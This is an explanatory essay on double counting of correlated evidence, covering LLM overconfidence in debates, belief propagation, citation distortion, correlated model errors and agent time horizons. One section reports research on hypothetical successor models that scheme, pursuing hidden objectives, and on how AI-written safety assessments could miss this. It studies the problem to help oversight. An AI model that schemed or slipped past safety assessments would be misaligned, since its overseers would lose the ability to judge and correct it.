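People often ask an AI model whether its own answer is correct. The value of the model's approval depends on how often it approves wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of questions right, then approves 95 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 70 percent to only 73 percent. If the model approved only 20 percent of its wrong answers, its approval would raise that chance to 92 percent.

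Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested how well language models judge their own performance. They ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Since exactly one side wins each debate, the two ratings should add up to 100, and the average over all debaters should be 50.

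The models' average confidence rose from 72.9 percent after the opening speeches to 83.3 percent by the final round, although they had by then read their opponents' arguments. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides ended at least 75 percent confident, so knowing that one debater was this confident would not have helped anyone guess who had won.

High confidence could be reasonable for a strong model debating weaker ones, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, the average started at 50 and rose to 57.1. The instruction removed most of the overconfidence by supplying the right answer, which is seldom possible outside an experiment.

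People show this kind of overconfidence too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters whose average confidence was 65 percent, though it varied much more from person to person. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Predicting the winner of a debate is also different from judging whether an answer is correct. Prasad and Nguyen mention earlier research on factual questions in which a language model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well after initial training, but less well after further training on human ratings. Self-assessment can therefore be informative, but users need to measure how informative it is by comparing it with independently checked answers.

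How often a model approves its own wrong answers depends on how it checks them. If it repeats the reasoning that produced a mistake, it will probably make the mistake again. If it also preferred answers written in its own style, it would approve more of its answers, whether correct or wrong, and its approval would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Asking the same question several times in separate conversations can expose an answer that was little more than a guess, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Running code or looking up a quotation is a better check because the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its answer. A second model can also help, to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

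## Counting the same evidence more than once

If the three biographers the historian relies on all copied the year 1794 from one catalogue, she still has some evidence, unlike in a purely circular argument, because whoever compiled the catalogue may have had good reasons for the date. But a reader who treats the biographies as separate sources counts those reasons three times.

### Passing messages between claims

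In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how a program can calculate credences in a large network of claims through small local steps. *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) describes a version of the method. Each link between two claims records how well they fit together, and the program passes messages in both directions along it. To prepare the message from claim A to claim B, the program combines A's own evidence with the messages from A's other neighbours, then adjusts the result for the strength of the link. It leaves out B's message to A because otherwise B's own evidence would come back to B as if it were new. The credence in a claim combines its own evidence with all the messages it receives.

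Pearl proved that this method gives exact answers on a *tree*, a network with only one path between any two claims. Suppose an archivist has three undated letters, each from either 1794 or 1795, and has no initial reason to prefer either year. She compares the ink of the first and second letters, and the result is nine times as likely if they are from the same year as if they aren't. Comparing the second and third letters gives the same result. A faint postmark on the first letter favours 1794 by 2 to 1. The letters form a chain, which is a kind of tree, and the method correctly gives them credences of 0.67, 0.63 and 0.61 for 1794.

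She then compares the first and third letters, again with a ratio of 9, which closes the chain into a loop. The ink shows only whether two letters share a year, not which year it is, so her credence for the first letter should still be 0.67. But the program now passes the postmark evidence from the first letter to the second, then to the third, and back to the first, where it counts it as new evidence from the third letter. It does the same in the other direction. The credence for the first letter rises to 0.80 after one trip around the loop and 0.84 after two, and it settles at 0.87. It doesn't reach certainty because the links are imperfect and the evidence gets weaker on each trip.

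Weiss proved that the damage is limited in a network with a single loop, if each claim has only two possible values. The credences of claims in the loop may be wrong, but they end up on the correct side of 0.5, because the program overcounts all the evidence in the loop equally. They can even be corrected. As the messages settle, their changes shrink by a fixed factor k from one lap to the next. If p is the credence the program reaches, the correct one is

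(p + k(1 − p)) / (1 + k).

In the archivist's case, k is about 0.38, and the formula turns 0.87 back into 0.67. Whenever k is positive, the uncorrected credence is too extreme.

For claims outside the loop, the program's answer can be on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose the archivist compares a fourth letter only with the first, again with a ratio of 9, and the fourth letter's postmark favours 1795 by 2 to 1. Her credence that the fourth letter is from 1794 should be 0.46. The program gives 0.52 because it counts the first postmark several times and so gives it more weight than the fourth letter's postmark.

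Despite these errors, engineers had excellent results with the method on networks with loops, most famously in *turbo codes*, which correct errors in transmitted data. Exaggerated confidence is often tolerable in a decoder, which mainly decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, but not when someone must judge whether a risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) notes that the method often performs poorly on networks with loops, and that researchers have proposed variants to deal with the double counting for as long as there has been interest in the method.

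### When agreement should raise confidence

Agreement between reports is often excellent evidence. The philosophers Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson have studied the conditions under which it is. Two of these matter most. Each report must have some credibility of its own, meaning a likelihood ratio above 1, and the reports must be independent given the truth. In symbols, for reports E₁ and E₂ and a claim H,

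P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same must hold if H is false. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Good witnesses are not independent in the ordinary sense, since hearing one of them makes it easier to guess what the next will report. The condition is that the truth accounts for the whole of this connection. In the earlier terminology, it screens off each report from the other.

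Suppose the historian's letter is equally likely to be from any of ten years. Each biographer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful biographers always give the right year, and careless ones pick one of the ten at random. A biographer then gives 1794 with probability 0.55 if the letter is from that year and 0.05 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 11.

| What the reader has | Credence in 1794 |
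|---|---|
| No biography | 0.10 |
| One biography that gives 1794 | 0.55 |
| Two independent biographies that do | 0.93 |
| Three independent biographies that do | 0.99 |
| Three that copied a catalogue as reliable as one biographer | 0.55 |
| Three by biographers who are certain to have guessed | 0.10 |

A mere suspicion of copying also greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 50% chance that the second biographer copied the first, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 instead of 11.

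When the biographies are independent, their agreement is also evidence that the biographers are careful. A single biography leaves the reader's credence that its author is careful at 0.5. If a second biographer independently gives the same year, this credence rises to 0.85, because two careless biographers would seldom pick the same year out of ten. Similarly, Roxanne could not use her petrol gauge's own readings to learn that it worked, but she could have learned this by comparing them with a second gauge that had separate faults.

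If nobody knows whether the biographers copied, shared mistakes are a useful sign. Careful writers agree because they are all correct, but there are many ways to be wrong, so two writers who misspell the mill's name in the same unusual way probably have a common source.

### Coherence and truth

These conditions cause difficulty for the coherentist idea that beliefs are justified by fitting together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis, who had argued that all knowledge must start from something certain, imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. He observed that their agreement can make the story highly probable. He thought that memories support each other in this way, provided that each is slightly credible to begin with.

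Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in the 1980s, replied that Lewis's example doesn't need the proviso and that agreement can create credibility where there was none. Agreement can greatly strengthen weak evidence, but the arithmetic supports Lewis when the reports carry no evidence at all. If every report has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and the reports are independent given the truth, their combined ratio is also 1, however many there are. Olsson made this point against coherentism in *Against Coherence* (2005).

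Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson each proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent set of reports is the more probable one, even when the reports are independent and partly credible and other relevant factors are equal. This counts against coherentists who accept that beliefs need a little initial credibility but still hold that greater coherence makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true. Agreement can still have value, as the biographies show, but its value depends on how the reports came about. We can't tell that from how well they fit together, since the chapters of a good novel also fit together very well, because one person wrote them all.

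### Why people miss the repetition

People often double-count evidence even when they know exactly how it was produced. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group of 47 saw all four estimates, while another group of 47 saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one other computer's. Before starting, everyone had to pass a quiz on how the figures they would see were produced.

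In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw computer A's estimate of 12, then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the hidden estimates with simple arithmetic, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. Someone who just averages the four messages gives computer A a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4 and answers 9.88. Across these groups and two more that played for triple stakes, the median answer was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages.

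The container actually held 10 items, so the people who double-counted happened to do better on this task. Double counting makes answers depend too much on one source, whose errors sometimes bring an answer closer to the truth by chance. It doesn't push answers in one direction in the long run.

Answers differed significantly between the two groups in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person from 0, for fully undoing the repetition, to 1, for taking the messages at face value. The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other. Most people scored near 0 or 1, so those who erred typically missed the repetition altogether rather than correcting for it too little.

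Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error. Simplifying the task to two computers and one average eliminated the double counting. It came back when Enke and Zimmermann added redundant messages, although the arithmetic stayed the same. The error also fell substantially in another version, in which each person had five tasks with separate estimates and five with averages, and the instructions stressed the difference. The participants could evidently do the arithmetic, and their main difficulty was seeing that they needed to.

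The experiment was artificial, and in one respect it was easier than real life, because newspaper readers seldom have a diagram showing who got which information from whom. Enke and Zimmermann also found signs of the same error when they showed people real newspaper reports of German economic forecasts. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own.

### Many citations of a few experiments

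Scientific papers state their sources, so a patient reader can draw a diagram of which papers cite which. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

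He then used a method like the ones internet search engines use to find the ten most authoritative papers in the network. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained relevant experimental data, and those four came from one laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, reported on 35 patients. The laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 of these patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to experimental data, 94 percent went to the four supportive papers and 6 percent to the six critical ones. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

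Greenberg also counted *citation paths*, the chains that lead from one paper to the next. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths, and 95 percent of them ran through four review articles by one research group. Other papers cited these reviews, which contained no new data on the claim and cited the same few experiments. So a doctor who read twenty papers might find twenty statements of the claim and dozens of references, nearly all of which led back to one laboratory.

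Papers usually cite earlier papers, so a reader who follows the citations rarely returns to the paper she started from. But several paths can lead her to the same experiment. These paths form a loop if we ignore the direction of the citations, and such a loop is enough to cause double counting.

Claims also changed as they were repeated. One study found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found traces in a few fibres of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths. In other cases, a paper stated as fact what its source had only proposed as a hypothesis.

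Greenberg tested how much the neglect of critical papers mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical work available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. His study covers a single claim, which he chose for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common such distortions are. It shows that the claim appeared far better supported in the literature than the number of separate experiments could justify, but not that the claim is false.

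Text written by AI systems could spread a claim in the same way, but faster. If one system writes an article with a wrong date and another finds the article and cites it, a reader who consults both will see two sources for the date when there is only one.

### Research written by AI systems

Some AI developers hope to use AI systems for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such research could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. In their scenario, many copies of one model, Agent N, study whether its successor, Agent N+1, is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. Humans and AI systems then combine the research into an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates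 the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming.

Errors in this research are likely to be related. Copies of one model share weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Different models trained on similar data, or trained to satisfy the same automatic judge, can inherit the same biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and training on their approval tends to remove the mistakes they notice and leave those they don't. The papers may also share methods or a theoretical framework.

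Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, such as the *persona selection model*, in which a trained system acts like one of the characters it learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers may be undermined at once.

Suppose a paper comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the new model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. Each favourable paper has a likelihood ratio of 3, and ten independent ones have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Starting from even odds, they raise the credence that the model is safe to above 0.9999.

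Now suppose that those probabilities hold only if a shared assumption is true. There is a 10 percent chance that it is false, and then every paper comes out favourable whether or not the model is safe. The likelihood ratio of ten favourable papers is

(0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1) = 0.4138 / 0.1000,

or about 4. From even odds, the credence that the model is safe is only about 0.81. The ratio could not exceed 10 even if a safe model were certain to pass every test, because there is always a 10 percent chance of seeing ten favourable papers about a scheming model.

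| Favourable papers, none unfavourable | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 2.1 |

After the fourth paper, each further favourable one weakens the case. If the tests work, even a safe model should fail about one in ten of them, so a long run of passes suggests that the tests would pass any model. Nine favourable papers and one unfavourable one would have a likelihood ratio of about 2,800, because the one failure proves that a model can fail the tests. Real papers would not follow such a neat rule, and a false assumption would rarely make every result favourable, but unanimous results can still be a warning.

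A mistaken assessment also affects later models. If people wrongly conclude that Agent 1 is safe, they deploy it, and it helps assess Agent 2. Suppose an agent has a 0.95 chance of being safe if its assessor was safe, and only 0.2 otherwise. If Agent 0 is certainly safe, the chain formula gives Agent 5 a probability of about 0.85. An assessment that took Agent 4's safety for granted would still give 0.95. Mistakes can also pass down without bad intent. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, all later research that uses the measure inherits the flaw.

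Human research has the same weaknesses, as the myositis papers show, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect the problem to be worse for AI-written research because copies of one model are more alike than human researchers are and can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. They add that in most sciences later experiments expose old mistakes, whereas people might deploy a dangerous model before discovering that its assessment was wrong. Their case rests mostly on argument, but several researchers have measured how alike AI systems' errors are.

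### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a set of test results kept at Stanford, the average was 60 percent. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice.

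Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more of the same mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. This makes agreement between models less useful as a check, since people who want a second opinion will usually ask another good model.

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers random, an answer they agree on is right 98 percent of the time. Now suppose the second model fails on half the questions the first gets wrong, and when both fail, they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 92 percent of the time. Agreement is still good evidence, but the chance that an agreed answer is wrong has risen from 2 to 8 percent. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when one model graded others.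 The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it would have given the same ones.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how the models were made. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people and unrelated models may all choose it, so the agreement expected from random choice is too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a better baseline, which uses the remaining models to estimate how often a given pair's wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. Agreement above that level is evidence about the pair itself. Agreement that comes only from a tempting option still misleads anyone who counts votes.

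In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 moderately good models had made independent mistakes, the vote should have been almost perfect. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That figure is weak support, because at least one of 15 random guesses among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

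Forecasts may be even more closely related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three forecasts are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 at 0.2.

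The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from other research. A surprising event also makes every forecaster err in the same direction, even if each reasoned well and independently. It is still safe to say that consulting three of these models gives much less than three times the evidence.

### Making the shared parts visible

One remedy is to write down what the pieces of evidence have in common. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants often prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues point to *Assurance 2.0*, a method for safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020. It uses *Bayesian belief networks* to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

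In such a network, the assumption shared by the ten papers becomes a separate claim linked to each paper. The analyst supposes first that it is true and then that it is false, works out how strong the papers' evidence is in each case, and weights each result by the probability of its case. This method produced the ratio of 4, and it also solves the archivist's problem. If she supposes that the first letter is from 1794, and then that it is from 1795, no evidence can pass round the loop in either case, so she can combine them without counting the postmark twice.

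The map also shows which further research would help. Ten more papers that relied on the same assumption would reduce the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, even if all were favourable. One favourable paper that didn't rely on the assumption would raise it to 12. A study that reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10 to 1 percent would raise it to 35.

These figures depend heavily on the 10 percent, which would in practice be a guess. A map also contains only the connections its makers thought of. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the papers in a group can be dependent even when no two of them are. Suppose the first two papers each have an even chance of being flawed, independently, and the third is flawed only when exactly one of those two is. Any two of the three are independent, but if you know whether two are flawed, you know whether the third is. The connections can also change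 suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

Large maps are also hard to use. Twenty uncertain assumptions have over a million combinations of true and false, although programs can often avoid working through all of them. One response is to rely on fewer papers, but somebody has to choose them, and if an AI system does, the assessment depends on its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a system produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has learned. They would score these studies by how well another system can predict the original conclusions from them. Human reviewers would have less to read, but a perfect score would show only that the new studies match the old ones, including any mistake the old ones share.

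The paper also finds that existing methods for supervising AI work, such as debate between AI systems, don't yet have a good way to combine probabilities that depend on each other. It proposes testing AI systems on sets of related events with known outcomes to measure directly whether they account for this dependence. An assessor that treated every event as independent would be wrong about many at once more often than its stated confidence implied.

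## Errors in the step-by-step reasoning of AI systems

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this makes long answers likely to fail. If every step has the same chance of going wrong and the model can't repair its mistakes, the chance of a flawless answer shrinks exponentially with its length. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

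Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more hopeful point. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete with overall probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent, 6,931. A barely visible improvement on a test of single steps can therefore make a model capable of tasks ten times as long.

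LeCun's conclusion depends on the error rate and on the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every step, independent and impossible to correct. The last assumption matters a great deal, because a model that makes errors in 1 percent of steps but repairs nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, and so has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error. Even an uncorrected error may do no harm, because a conclusion can be true when a step towards it is false.

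Differences in error rate between problems can also raise the average chance of getting every step right. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.1 percent per step on half of its problems and 1.9 percent on the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of 100 correct steps is 90 percent on the first half and 15 percent on the second. That averages 53 percent, compared with 37 percent if every step had a 1 percent error rate. The errors are no longer independent, since one error is a sign that the problem is one of the harder ones. Mixing easy and hard steps within every problem does not have this benefit.

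Current models often write correct answers that are thousands of tokens long, so either they make fatal errors on far fewer than 1 percent of tokens, or they repair many of their errors.

### Adding numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure errors in carrying out a plan separately from errors in making one. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

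All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would have been 86 percent. Instead, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate they became. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest it happens because models learn in training to continue a text the way it has been going. They also found it in more realistic tasks, and larger models were no less prone to it.

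Self-conditioning makes LeCun's third assumption more plausible. It makes recovery less likely after a mistake, which matters most in tasks where recovery is possible. It can't explain the first mistake, since the history contains no errors until then, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be the reason.

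Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers at once without it, but GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy when it reasoned in writing, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and a model can add them in any order, so this rate is a poor guide to errors in a long legal or scientific argument. The models also date from 2025. But the experiment refutes the claim that systems that write one token at a time must have a high error rate per step.

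### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord, who co-wrote the paper on very small probabilities, has applied a similar model to more realistic tasks. The research organisation METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each task takes skilled people. An agent's *50 percent horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its *80 percent horizon* is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed 80 percent of the time.

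*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take, is the same however far it has got. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be its half-life. An agent with a one in two chance of completing one day's work would have a one in four chance of completing two days' work.

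This model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimates on its original set of tasks were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes in that case.

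Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the standard curve puts the chance of failure on very short tasks near zero. When an agent fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes too shallow, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. If every task under 15 minutes were counted as a success, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a better record, but its 50 percent horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9 and its 80 percent horizon would nearly double. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's method also made the curves slightly shallower.

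Errors in the human times have a similar effect. The table compares several ways of estimating the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| One slope for all models, adjusted | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |
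| A survival curve with a changing hazard, adjusted | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 0.18 |

METR warns that the adjustments are very uncertain. They close a good part of the gap, but none of them reaches 0.32.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. In that range, a slight change in an agent's success rate changes its time horizon a lot. The 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 is in this range.

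Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task. The success rate on tasks of length t is exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. A k of 0.6 implies a horizon ratio of 0.15, which is much closer to the figures for the Opus models.

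However, such a falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 20 hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Its overall 50 percent horizon is then about 1 hour 58 minutes and its 80 percent horizon 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

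Real tasks differ in how likely a model is to complete them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

Repeated runs provide a test of Ord's original idea. If an agent has a constant hazard on each task, it is as likely to succeed twice on a task of length t as once on a task twice as long, because both require it to survive the same total time. This remains true on average when the hazard differs between tasks, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In general, two successes at length t are as likely as one at length 2^(1/k) × t.

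Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used this relation to estimate k from METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall within a task. For five leading models in the original data, k was above 1, which suggests that hazards rise. In the newer, larger data, this result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears for tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Zhao adds that k could exceed 1 simply because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Settling how hazards change within a task would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which he then checked.

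Newer figures also fit poorly with a single constant hazard. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of its internal research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35 percent of those that take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21 percent. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the longer tasks may be of a different kind. But the figures are a further reason not to predict success on long tasks by multiplying success rates on short ones.

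The choice of curve matters even more for high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's standard curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as the standard curve does.

### Following doubt through a chain

Success rates describe an agent's record over many tasks. Someone who has a single piece of AI reasoning in front of her needs to know how far to trust that one. She could score each step, but a step can follow perfectly from a mistake. Suppose a model works out the cost of a school trip:

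1. There are 48 pupils and 4 teachers, so 52 people are going.
2. A bus seats 25, so two buses are enough.
3. Each bus costs £300, so the buses cost £600.
4. Museum tickets cost £5, so 52 tickets cost £260.
5. The total is £860.

Two buses seat only 50, so line 2 is wrong and the right total is £1,160. But a checker that tests whether each line follows from the lines above it will reject only line 2, because lines 3 and 5 follow from the wrong number of buses.

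Two methods from 2025, ARES and premise-linked chains, address this by checking each step only against premises already judged sound. In the example, such a checker would record that line 3 rests on line 2, line 4 on line 1, and line 5 on lines 3 and 4. It would reject lines 2, 3 and 5 and keep lines 1 and 4, so a user could correct the number of buses without recalculating the tickets.

The method can also use probabilities. Suppose the checker gives line 2 a 0.3 chance of being right if line 1 is right, and every other line a 0.98 chance if its premises are right. For simplicity, assume that a line with a false premise is always wrong.

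| Line | Rests on | Score given its premises | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People | the question | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Number of buses | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3. Cost of buses | 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 4. Cost of tickets | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5. Total | 3 and 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The average of the five separate scores is 0.84, but this does not measure how likely the total is to be right. Multiplying the final probabilities of lines 3 and 4 to get line 5 would also be a mistake, though a small one here, because both lines depend on line 1 and the product would count the uncertainty in line 1 twice.

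The result is only as reliable as the scores and the map of which lines depend on which. If the language model that wrote the reasoning also supplies both, it may miss its own errors.

Other methods estimate uncertainty from how much a model's behaviour varies. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each step into a new part and a part inherited from earlier steps. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 bit when it is equally likely to give either of two answers.

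Suppose an agent is looking up the year a composer died, and two composers share the name. It picks each with probability 0.5. If it picks the first, it answers "1794" 90 percent of the time and "1812" otherwise. If it picks the second, these proportions are reversed. After either choice, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Over both choices, the two years are equally likely, so the total entropy is 1 bit, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the choice of composer. Someone who repeatedly asked for the final answer after the agent had picked the first composer would see 90 percent agreement and miss more than half of the uncertainty.

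Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible choice at every step. UProp instead follows a limited number of complete runs and samples some alternatives at each step. If the alternatives at one step are close in meaning, it treats the next step as inheriting little uncertainty. Similarity in meaning can be a poor guide, since two nearly identical searches may lead to different composers, and two very different searches may lead to the same page.

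Duan and colleagues tested UProp on tasks that involved operating a computer and answering questions using Wikipedia. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. UProp improved on the single-step methods by 2.3 to 11 percent. *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 20 percent for SAUP, which weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation. According to Duan and colleagues, SAUP needs examples with known answers from the same type of task to learn these weights.

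The main weakness of these methods is that a model's token probabilities are not credences in claims. They depend partly on wording, so a model may split its probability between "1794" and "in 1794" even though both give the same year. Researchers can correct for this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The harder problem is that the probabilities show only how consistently a model gives an answer. If it makes the same mistake every time, the entropy of its answers is zero and remains zero when tracked through ten steps.

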